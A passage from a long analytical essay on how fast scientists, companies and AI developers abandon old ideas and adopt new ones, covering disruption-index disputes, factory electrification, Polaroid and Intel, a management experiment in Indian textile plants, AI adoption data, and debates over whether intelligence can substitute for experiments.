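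Scholars may stay attached to their old work partly because other people expect them to. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. If he is right, making these scholars' minds more flexible would not entirely remove the attachment.

Differences in retirement rules also gave the team something close to an experiment on a whole workforce. American universities could no longer force academics to retire at 70 after 1994, while British academics had to retire at 65 until 2011. The papers that American scholars cited then became older relative to those that British scholars cited, according to *Why science is becoming less innovative*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

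### Does the index measure disruption?

In a reply published in June 2026, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, the Quebec sociologists Larrègue and Gingras point out that three later papers are enough to give a paper a high score. If two cite it without its references and one cites it with them, D is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, but three citations are too little evidence to call the paper a breakthrough.

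Larrègue and Gingras then ranked countries using the data behind the *Science* article. Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%, although the *Science* article had presented both as examples of young, disruptive workforces. Career age cannot explain the gap between China and the two leaders, because the average was between 5.2 and 5.5 years in all three countries. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones.

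The retirement result also looks weak. The difference in age between American and British references was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries long before 1994. Larrègue and Gingras, using a different database, found that the average reference age from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none of them scores higher on disruption than the United States.

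Evans has also helped revise how researchers should read the index. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) examined the citations that raise a paper's disruption score. In about 74% of them, the citing paper cited neither the original paper's references nor the later work that built on it. This often happens when a scientist borrows a tool, dataset or software from another field. Such borrowing raises the original paper's score because the work may be very useful, even though it has not displaced anything.

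These results don't rule out an effect of age. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* searches for new ideas in the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 instead of using the index. Younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas, and the teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author. Experience therefore seems to help when someone younger is choosing what to try, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that older researchers hold back younger ones.

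The effect of age also depends on how often scientists change fields. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists entered new fields as they published more papers. Disruption scores fell with career age for everyone, but scientists who kept changing fields scored about as high late in their careers as specialists did at the start. Those who kept changing fields also published fewer papers. The study relies on the disputed disruption index and does not show that specialists would score higher if they changed fields. Still, it suggests that staying in one field for a long time may explain some of the apparent effect of age.

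Another measure reverses the trend. *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study published that October of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years. The researchers counted a disruptive paper as lasting only if later work did not displace it. The chance of producing a lasting disruptive paper rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after forty years. But senior scientists' fame may keep their papers in circulation, and author lists do not show whose idea a paper was. The result mainly shows how much the trend depends on the way disruption is defined.

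The argument over the index has itself been slow. A 2023 article in *Nature* used it to argue that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. Vincent Holst and colleagues objected that the decline came largely from faulty data and the handling of papers with no references. Curry and Waltman complain that *Nature* took three years to publish the objection and the original authors' response, and that the two sides are still arguing. The critics didn't need a laboratory, but they couldn't use all the original data because part of it belonged to a commercial database. Faster reading would have done little to shorten the wait for publication or supply the missing data.

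### Deep learning as a paradigm change

AI has gone through its own paradigm change. Before 2012, machine learning researchers knew about deep neural networks, which process data through many layers of simple units, but most considered them impractical to run and theoretically inelegant. That year a deep network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in recognising objects in images. Over the next decade, deep learning displaced many of the statistical methods that researchers had built their careers on.

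In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Bao, Lu and Li followed 5,359 researchers through this change. All had published at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS, the field's two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, the team used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely a researcher's new papers resembled the researcher's earlier ones. They compared this persistence score with how many papers the researcher published at the two conferences and how highly those papers ranked by citations.

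From 2013 onwards, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and grew afterwards. Researchers who carried on as before were therefore slow to receive any signal to stop, and they published more in the meantime. Continuing the same work may have been a sensible career choice even for someone who could see where the field was heading.

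Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers with more past success, and those in long-standing teams, adapted more slowly. But their main regression compares different years in the same person's career, so it shows only that people stayed closer to their earlier work after productive years and when working with familiar colleagues. The citation penalty for persistence is also less certain than the main result implies. When the team matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent member ranked on average only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

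The machine learning conferences changed faster than Planck would have expected, while many experts in the older methods were still active. In 2013 several deep learning pioneers founded a new conference, ICLR, and over the next decade the topics at ICML and NeurIPS moved steadily closer to ICLR's. Bao and colleagues contrast this with the biomedical subfields, where outsiders moved in after a death. In machine learning, newcomers had an opening because the established researchers' expertise had lost some of its value. The team found no strong evidence that the cohort's output or citation rank declined with career age.

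Shared test images probably helped, because researchers could compare methods themselves instead of relying on the pioneers' claims. The study starts too late to explain the longer delay before AlexNet. Researchers had discussed deep networks for decades, but slow computers, as well as disbelief, held the networks back. More open-minded researchers might have tried larger networks earlier, but they would still have needed hardware that could run them.

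### From these effects to years of delay

None of these researchers gives the delay in years, but the data on biomedical deaths can be used to estimate it roughly. The estimate assumes that a subfield changes direction once outsiders have contributed a certain number of papers, and that this takes ten years while the star is alive. If outsiders publish 8.6% more after the star's death, they need 10/1.086, or about 9.2 years. If only the most-cited 1% of papers matter, the increase is 38% and the time falls to a little over seven years. On these assumptions, one dominant scientist delays a subfield's change of direction by between nine months and three years per decade.

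That is a substantial delay, though far shorter than the decades that Planck's principle seems to imply. The estimate could be too low, because a death removes one person and leaves other famous scientists, the referees and the grant panels in place. It could also be too high, because more papers do not necessarily mean faster progress, and the fall in collaborators' output suggests that star scientists help their fields as well as hinder them.

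The citation studies are even harder to convert into a delay for a whole field. A senior scientist may cite work that is four years older than what a beginner cites, but the field as a whole is not four years behind, because beginners are reading the newer papers. The largest change to careers in any of these studies was the end of compulsory retirement in the United States. If it affected citations at all, it made references three or four months older, and nobody has shown that it delayed the acceptance of a theory.

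Researchers can't measure the full delay that careers and reputations cause, because the scientists in every comparison group have them too. The figures also include time spent on research, because outsiders who entered a subfield after a death had to learn the subject, find money and run experiments before they could publish. The five years they took to make up for the lost papers therefore reflect some testing as well as the effects of status. Replacing scientists with AI systems would remove the career incentives but not the need for experiments, and it might introduce new habits if the systems all favoured the same familiar ideas.

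## How long companies take to change: histories, adoption data and field experiments

Many companies get through a revision cycle faster than sciences do. Managers need the support of only their own staff, lenders and customers, not a whole profession, and competitors should take their business if they cling to a mistake. But a company usually has to replace machines and routines as well as beliefs, and that work can continue after the argument is settled. For AI, the two delays that matter are the time AI developers take to produce a better system and the time other firms take to put AI to use.

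### Factory electrification

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that electricity had gone through the same stage, with American factories needing about forty years to gain much from it.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) dates Thomas Edison's first central power stations to 1881. Electric motors began to supply more than half of the power for factory machinery only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929. Most of the figures below come from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

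| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | About half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 87% in the forty years to 1919 and by another 72% in the next ten. David found that the surge in the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of small motors on the factory floor. Electricity was not the only cause, since factories were also using more machines to move materials in that decade.

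The late surge is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose electrified plants have unit costs lower by a fraction c, and let s be their share of output. Average cost is then proportional to 1 − cs, and productivity grows at the rate

g = c·s′ / (1 − cs)

where s′ is the yearly rise in s. If adoption follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve, s′ is greatest when half of output comes from electrified plants. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so g peaks a little later. David used this kind of reasoning to argue in 1990 that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers. He also warned against reading the future course of computing off the electrical curve.

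Arithmetic doesn't explain why reaching half took forty years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion to smaller shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. The shafts and belts all turned from morning to night, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Manufacturers first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts and belts. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The last step, called unit drive, was to put a motor on every machine and remove the shafts.

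Early customers bought motors to save fuel, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The larger gain came from layout. Once no machine depended on a shaft, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been and put up lighter buildings. An engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 said output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Owners of factories built around a shaft could get little of this gain without rebuilding.

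The idea was therefore available well before most firms acted on it. In 1895 some engineers were already arguing for a motor on every tool, which others thought extreme. By 1904 most observers expected one on nearly all large tools. David's 1990 article, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), attributes the delay largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Architects and engineers also had to work out the new layout separately for many kinds of factory. Faster designers would have shortened that work, but they would not have made it profitable to replace a factory that still worked.

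*Gains from factory electrification*, Damron's study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, likewise concludes that established manufacturers' investments in older equipment kept them from taking full advantage of electricity. It also identifies two obstacles outside the factory, a lack of long-distance transmission lines and a lack of finance for the conversion.

Electricity was also expensive at first. According to David, the main components of a general supply system were in place only around 1902 or 1903. The real price of power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before that, by 6.8% a year in the decade after, and by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. Some owners who kept their steam engines in 1900 were probably right that switching was not yet worth the cost.

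Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, separated the effect of expensive power from that of reluctance to change. Early stations could not send electricity far, so factories near a hydroelectric plant got cheap power first, and industries that used a lot of power had the most to gain from it. The productivity gap between these industries and others in the same county grew faster in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, a difference already visible in 1900. By 1920, being near hydropower had added about 10% to the productivity growth of an industry with high energy needs relative to one with low needs. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries had also bought more machinery and changed their mix of workers.

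When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, the familiar long delay reappeared. Their result suggests that much of the forty-year delay was a wait for cheap power, and that factories reorganised fairly quickly once they had it. The study used a census taken every ten years, so it could not distinguish a two-year delay from an eight-year one, but either would be far shorter than forty years.

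### Polaroid and Intel

Many factory owners knew what electricity could do but had reasons to wait. Polaroid, which made instant cameras, had digital imaging technology but misjudged what to do with it. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) used Polaroid to study how managers' beliefs about the world influence what a firm looks for and what it learns to do well.

Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research and development budget on the field. By 1993 the group had a working prototype of a consumer digital camera with about a million pixels, arguably the first, according to Gavetti in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, published by the Tuck School of Business. The company did not start selling its digital camera until 1996, at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. A year later, more than 90% of its revenue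 still came from older products, and in 2001 it went bankrupt. Many of these dates come from *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies.

Gavetti blames the belief that profit came from film. Polaroid had always sold cameras at or below cost and made its money on film, as razor companies do on blades, but a digital camera used no film. The digital group thought the company should make the cameras anyway, but senior managers disagreed and moved the group to a digital X-ray machine, which failed. More research would not have helped much, because the engineers were already at the frontier. Better judgement by senior managers might have saved the years between the prototype and the bankruptcy.

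It is less obvious what the managers should have done instead. They were right that digital cameras would not be as profitable as film, and it is easier to see that film would decline than to find another business as good. Polaroid's larger rival Kodak tried to find one. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of company documents and found limited evidence of inertia. From the 1980s onwards, Kodak gave digital technology its own business units, sold several digital products and bought imaging firms, but it still went bankrupt. The comparison weakens the usual lesson drawn from Polaroid, though Tripsas and Gavetti deserve credit for publishing their diagnosis a year before Polaroid collapsed.

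Intel made a comparable break faster. It had more or less created the memory chip market and held nearly all of it around 1970. Japanese producers pulled ahead between 1978 and 1984 with better quality and lower prices. Stanford GSB (1996) reports that many of Intel's top managers still thought of it as a memory company when its share of that market had fallen to 2 or 3%.

Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* tells the rest largely in the words of Andy Grove, one of the two executives who made the decision. While Intel's microprocessors sold well, it could afford to lose money on memory. Sales dried up in mid-1984, and a year of argument followed. Some managers wanted a giant new factory to compete with Japanese manufacturers, while others hoped for a better chip or a protected niche. In mid-1985 Grove asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a successor would do. Moore said a successor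 would leave the memory business, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0* says Intel announced the withdrawal to its staff on 10 October.

Grove describes months of resistance inside the company. Managers believed that Intel had to perfect its manufacturing methods on memory chips first, and that customers would leave a supplier that didn't offer a full range of products. Grove himself let a new head of the memory business persuade him to continue developing products that both men knew Intel had no plans to sell. Most customers were unconcerned when they heard. They had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that it had taken Intel a long time.

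Historians disagree about who changed course first. The management scholar Robert Burgelman, who taught a course with Grove, argued that middle managers had in effect made the choice in 1983 and 1984 by giving factory capacity to microprocessors. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer 2019) finds that Intel's leaders understood the strength of Japanese manufacturing later than most American chip executives did. Managers at National Semiconductor had seen the threat as early as 1977. On either account, the evidence was available years before the decision, so Intel is fairly good evidence that quicker or less attached minds would save time.

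They would have saved less time on the next stage, improving Intel's manufacturing. In the 1970s, only 10 to 20% of Intel's chips typically worked, and its production equipment ran about a fifth of the time. Engineers adopted Japanese methods and standardised the factories, but they matched their Japanese competitors only in the early 1990s, at least five years after the decision to leave memory. Intel was also lucky to have another business to move into. It had worked on microprocessors since 1970 and already supplied them for the IBM PC.

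Intel later showed that it could move quickly when it had no plant to rebuild. In late 1994 customers found a flaw in its Pentium processor. Intel at first refused to replace every faulty chip because it still saw itself as a supplier to computer makers, although its advertising had taught the public to see it as a consumer brand. After several weeks of uproar, it offered everyone an exchange.

### Adoption lags, firm survival and delayed gains

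We can't infer the typical delay from famous companies. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for a typical delay across countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the difference in income per head between countries to differences in adoption.

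Their average is weak evidence of how long people take to change their minds. A country may have no railways because it lacks money, engineers or a government that can buy land, even though its leaders know what a railway is for. An adoption lag also measures only the time until a technology arrives, and wide use takes longer. The finding that the lags have shortened is more relevant to AI, since customers need little new equipment to use software.

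Generative AI has spread quickly. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using it in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But most people used it only occasionally. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* relays an objection from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A computer also cost far more than a chatbot, so buying one was a firmer commitment.

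Firms show the same gap between having AI and relying on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, NBER working paper 34836, February 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years.

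These are the executives' own estimates, and executives may not notice small savings spread over a large staff. The survey also predates the stronger models of late 2026. Its findings still resemble David's description of the 1890s, when manufacturers bought motors but left the shafts in place.

A gain can also exist before the statistics record it. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson note that a new general-purpose technology needs a great deal of accompanying work, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures, which national accounts mostly leave out of output. If a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its ordering system, its measured output per worker falls by about 10%, although the firm is building something valuable. Once the new system is running, output rises with no recorded investment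 to explain it, so measured productivity growth is too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated American productivity with this hidden investment included. The adjustment for computer hardware and software raised the level of productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. Some of the apparent delay between buying computers and benefiting from them was therefore a measurement error. But the redesign still took time, because people had to do the work that the accounts missed. The model does not show how fast they could have done it.

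If firms cannot adapt, new ones may replace them. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues measured the rate of turnover in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. About half of any group of companies disappeared from the records within a decade, whatever their industry. The risk hardly depended on age, so a company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to vanish in the next year as one listed for five. With a constant risk and a half-life of ten years, the share of companies left after t years is

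S(t) = 2^(−t/10)

A quarter of companies remain after twenty years and a sixteenth after forty, which is how long factories took to electrify. This turnover could renew much of an economy within a generation even if no company ever changed how it worked, which would be Planck's principle applied to business. But many of the companies disappeared through mergers or takeovers, after which the same staff and factories may have carried on as before. The risk of disappearing is also constant across ages, which gives no support to the idea that companies grow rigid as they get older. If they did, older companies should fail more often, unless their experience or size offset the rigidity.

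### A field experiment in Indian textile plants

Histories and surveys cannot show whether a firm waited out of ignorance or for good reasons, because nobody can say what it would have done if it had known more. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested this directly with 17 firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth. The firms were large by local standards, but many stored yarn without labels, kept poor records of defects and repaired looms only when they broke.

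The researchers listed 38 standard management practices, covering quality control, maintenance, stock, staffing and orders. They then assigned firms to two groups at random, since the owners most eager for advice might have improved anyway. Consultants from an international firm spent a month in every plant, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. They stayed another four months in the 14 treatment plants to help make the changes, while the six control plants got only the first month.

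Treatment plants increased the share of the 38 practices that they used by about 38 percentage points, and control plants by about 12. In the first year, productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% relative to the control plants. Their cloth had fewer defects, and they kept less stock and produced more with the same looms. Bloom and colleagues estimated that profit rose by more than $300,000 a year per plant. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants.

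None of these practices was new, and few needed much equipment. The researchers found that the firms had not adopted them earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of a practice, while others had heard of it but didn't believe it would be profitable, for instance because they thought their cloth was already as good as that of other local mills. Competition had not forced them to change, partly because better-run firms could not easily expand. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm could run only as many plants as a few relatives had time to manage.

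This is the clearest evidence in this area that firms can lack knowledge they could use almost at once. A few months of outside help led to improvements that market pressure had not. AI could supply such advice much more cheaply than consultants can, and to thousands of plants at the same time, so this would be a good use of parallel AI labour. But the control plants suggest that advice alone is not enough. They received the diagnosis and the recommendations but improved less than a third as much as the plants where consultants stayed on the factory floor until the new routines were working, and some of that smaller improvement might have happened without any visit.

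The researchers returned nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used considerably more of them than the control plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had reached other firms in the study. Plants often dropped a practice when a manager left or when the directors had no time for it. An AI system that kept records and reminded people what to do might prevent some of that loss, although nobody tested this.

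The experiment covered only seventeen firms, all weaving in a protected market, where neglected improvements are unusually easy to find. A well-run American manufacturer in 2026 has probably adopted the equivalent practices already. The experiment also concerned methods that had worked elsewhere, whereas factory architects in 1905 and Polaroid's managers in 1993 had no proven answer to copy.

### Will AI adoption keep a human pace?

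In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor use these lags to forecast that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to suit them. Second Thoughts stresses, in a summary that both researchers checked in draft, that later steps also affect earlier ones. Developers learn what to fix only when people use a product for real work, so slow adoption can slow the next invention.

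They compare AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero played against itself and surpassed every human player after a few hours of training. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car collect better data, but each turn of the loop required driving on real roads, and the process took more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect the same in other fields. Firms keep much of what they know secret or never write it down, so developers cannot train a model on it. In hospitals, banks and transport, mistakes can have serious consequences, and people want a record of safe use before they rely on a system. The medical software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds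 of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends partly on companies and governments choosing to keep people in charge of AI systems. They think this should happen and expect that it will, because poorly controlled systems are bad for business and the law can require human control. Someone who doubts that companies will be this careful should expect faster adoption, even if they accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and cars.

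Their critics have two main replies. The first is that AI is more flexible than earlier technologies, so it might fit into existing jobs without firms having to reorganise. Electrification gives some reason for doubt. Owners who fitted electric motors into their old factories saved a little coal, but the large gains went to owners who rebuilt. Firms may likewise save less by having AI answer the same emails and fill in the same forms than by redesigning the work around it. Unlike a motor, however, AI could help plan the redesign.

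The second reply is that nobody has to wait for old firms to change. Second Thoughts notes that a startup could build itself around AI from the beginning, or a country with few rules could let its companies do so. These companies could then take customers from slower competitors. History supports this up to a point. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company in Connecticut built a factory with workshops in six separate wings. Devine thinks it would probably not have chosen this layout if a single set of shafts had driven its machines. Unlike Damron's established manufacturers, Keating had no old plant to write off.

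How fast the newcomers win depends on what they need besides AI. A new factory still needed a power supply in 1897. A new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients who trust it, and a new bank needs permission to take deposits. A company that sells software or translation needs much less, and could grow about as fast as customers are willing to switch. The Indian mills suggest that even free, profitable knowledge may not drive out badly run competitors when good firms cannot expand. Good firms there could not expand because trusted managers were scarce, a shortage that AI might relieve if owners were willing to trust it.

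The second reply therefore looks right for some industries and wrong for others, a difference that an average over the whole economy would hide. The historical lags of several decades are probably too long for firms that sell mainly information, but Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with older technologies seems a reasonable starting point for firms that have to build things or get approval.

### Using AI and improving AI

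These delays concern the use of AI across an economy, and are much weaker evidence about how quickly one AI system can help build the next. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticizes how often people confuse the two. It treats faster model development as likely, even though it expects deployment across the economy to remain slow.

An AI developer avoids much of what delayed the firms in this section. It can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it, usually without a regulator's approval, and its researchers can try the model without rebuilding a factory. They may still cling to a favourite method, as Intel's managers did, or find that the model doesn't help much until they reorganise their work. Measurements from inside AI companies show how far their work has already changed.

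Slow adoption can still hold back improvement in three ways, most directly through money. Training a leading model is very expensive, so a developer whose customers adopt slowly has to persuade investors to keep paying. Technologik quotes Amodei's warning that buying computing power for growth that arrives a year late could bankrupt Anthropic. Investors can cover such a shortfall for some time, but probably not for the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

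Developers also learn from customers, who find weaknesses that the developers' own tests miss, as hospitals did with the sepsis tool. How much this matters depends on the skill. A developer can check code automatically in-house, so programming skill can improve without waiting for many outside users, but a system meant to run a hospital ward has to learn from wards. People who expect fast progress add that skill at programming and research might carry over to other work. If it does, a developer could make much of the improvement before having to deal with slow customers.

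Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research contributes less to economic growth than many AI executives assume. American labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. It therefore expects most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary jobs, and expects AI to take over many of those before it can do all of a researcher's work. Since then, AI companies have handed over much of their own programming to AI, while most other firms report no effect. This is not the order the forecast would have led one to expect, although AI has not taken over all of research either.

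Epoch AI's point about hardware holds whichever jobs change first. If AI researchers run short of computing power for experiments, they need more chips, and AI can speed up chip production only if chipmakers adopt it widely. Chipmakers also depend on toolmakers, builders and electricity suppliers, so a power company that is slow to change its procedures could delay even an AI developer that changes quickly.

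## Can better thinking replace testing in the world?

An AI developer with all the chips and electricity it wanted would still have to find out whether its ideas worked. How long that takes depends partly on how much a very intelligent system could learn without running a test. Writers on AI have argued about this since at least 2008, mostly using reasoning and a few examples from science rather than experiments of their own.

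### Kelly and the first reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, used the word "thinkism" for what he saw as the mistake of supposing that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium in late 2008, found this mistake in a scenario popular with people who expected machines to overtake us soon. In that scenario, a new AI works out within hours how proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier, and someone mixes them into a microscopic machine that can build better ones.

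Kelly thought that no mind could discover how cells age by reading everything already published, because nobody has yet done the necessary experiments. Many of those experiments can't be hurried, because a cell's metabolism is slow. Similarly, physicists a thousand times cleverer than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles until somebody built the collider they needed. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which would still take time.

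Kelly still hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly, and denied only that the results would be instant. His shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that the most persistent scientists sometimes beat the cleverest. That is a poor reason to doubt AI, since software can repeat an experiment without tiring.

Protein folding has since become harder for Kelly's side to use as an example. Amodei points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where decades of physics modelling had not. But AlphaFold learned from existing data on protein structures, which laboratories had spent those decades measuring.

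*Think Twice*, a 2013 blog post, replies to Kelly that people often overlook what they could already work out. Ancient engineers had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. The post also argues that experiments could run faster than usual. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines.

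The historical examples are suggestive, but we can't tell how many of those centuries were due to a lack of ideas and how many to a lack of money or demand. The robotic system shows that researchers can run many more tests at once, but each test takes as long as before. *Think Twice* goes too far when it suggests that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds, because even a mind that fast would have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

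### How much do existing data contain?

Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim a few months before Kelly's essay, in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It describes a world where people are much cleverer on average and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, having sent a grid of about 4.2 million bits, and people have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives. People work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from a handful of grids.

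Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since one extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thought human scientists were so far from this limit that we can't learn anything from it about what a better mind could do.

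The story also contains good evidence for Kelly's view. After ten years of work on the first grid, two theories remain and nobody can choose between them. The second grid rules one out within its first 128 bits, or about two minutes of flickering. The third grid arrives ten years after the second and forces a major revision of the surviving theory.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) is a computational physicist's reply to the apple claim. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video would therefore show both apples falling straight down, with no sign that they attract each other, and the two-thousandth frame would add almost nothing to the first twenty. To measure this attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry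 Cavendish needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Commenters objected that general relativity may be simpler than Newton's theory when written as an equation, so a superintelligence might rank it highly without any special evidence. Yudkowsky also claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory, which makes his claim easier to defend but less useful. A mind that lists the right theory among many others won't have to think of it later, but it still doesn't know which theory to act on.

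*If Anyone Builds It* offers the real history of relativity as a better case. It says that the eight-year wait for the theory's eclipse test blocked no real progress because the theory already fitted Mercury's orbit. But in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein's prediction was still wrong. He found the mistake by further thought, not by a test, which supports the book's side. Still, anyone who had trusted the prediction in 1911 would have been wrong.

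### Five ways to save testing time

*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that some waiting for results is necessary, but argues that very intelligent minds could shorten it considerably. Between them, it and *Think Twice* suggest five ways to do this: reusing old data, running simulations, choosing more informative tests, running tests in parallel, and measuring a proxy that is available sooner than the outcome.

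Reusing old data saves the most time because it avoids a new test. It works only if somebody has already recorded a fact on which the rival theories disagree, as astronomers had with Mercury. Amodei thinks that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. It isn't clear that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

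A simulation can replace a test if its makers know the rules well enough to compute what will happen. Chess is the ideal case because its rules describe everything that matters. Engineers have also used simulation for some or all of the training that teaches robots to move. The method fails when the makers leave out something important. The apple in the physicist's rebuttal was computer-generated, and the software that drew it contained no law of gravitation, so studying the apple could not have revealed one. Chaotic systems are also hard to simulate, because tiny errors in the starting data grow so fast that, in Amodei's view, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can. *Think Twice* accepts that researchers would have to check simulations physically, but notes that they could then reuse the checked parts as often as they liked, so they would wait only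 once for each new piece of knowledge.

Better thinking can also get more out of each test. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests combining several tests in one and separating the results afterwards, which makes sense when thinking is easy and experiments are slow. Designers of space probes already do something similar by packing in as many experiments as they can and including general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth. But no analysis can separate two causes that always change together, which was the problem with the bismuth in Marshall's ulcer trial.

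Running tests side by side works well if researchers can design all of them in advance and have enough equipment and material. It fails if they need the result of one test to design the next, or if there is only one chance to look, as with an eclipse.

The last method is to measure something that changes early and predicts the outcome. A trial of a drug against ageing could take decades if researchers waited to see how long people lived. Amodei guesses that the greatest need in this field may be reliable biological markers of ageing, because they would allow much quicker trials. But a drug could change a marker without lengthening anyone's life, so researchers have to compare the marker with the real outcome at least once, either in old records or by waiting. Even then, a marker that worked for earlier drugs may be misleading for a new drug that works differently.

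Researchers can sometimes proceed without knowing which theory is right by preparing for each one. *If Anyone Builds It* says that the first GPS satellites carried two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without, so they would have worked either way. This makes sense when there are only two possibilities and preparing for both costs little. But if a disease had a thousand possible causes, doctors couldn't give a patient all the treatments at once.

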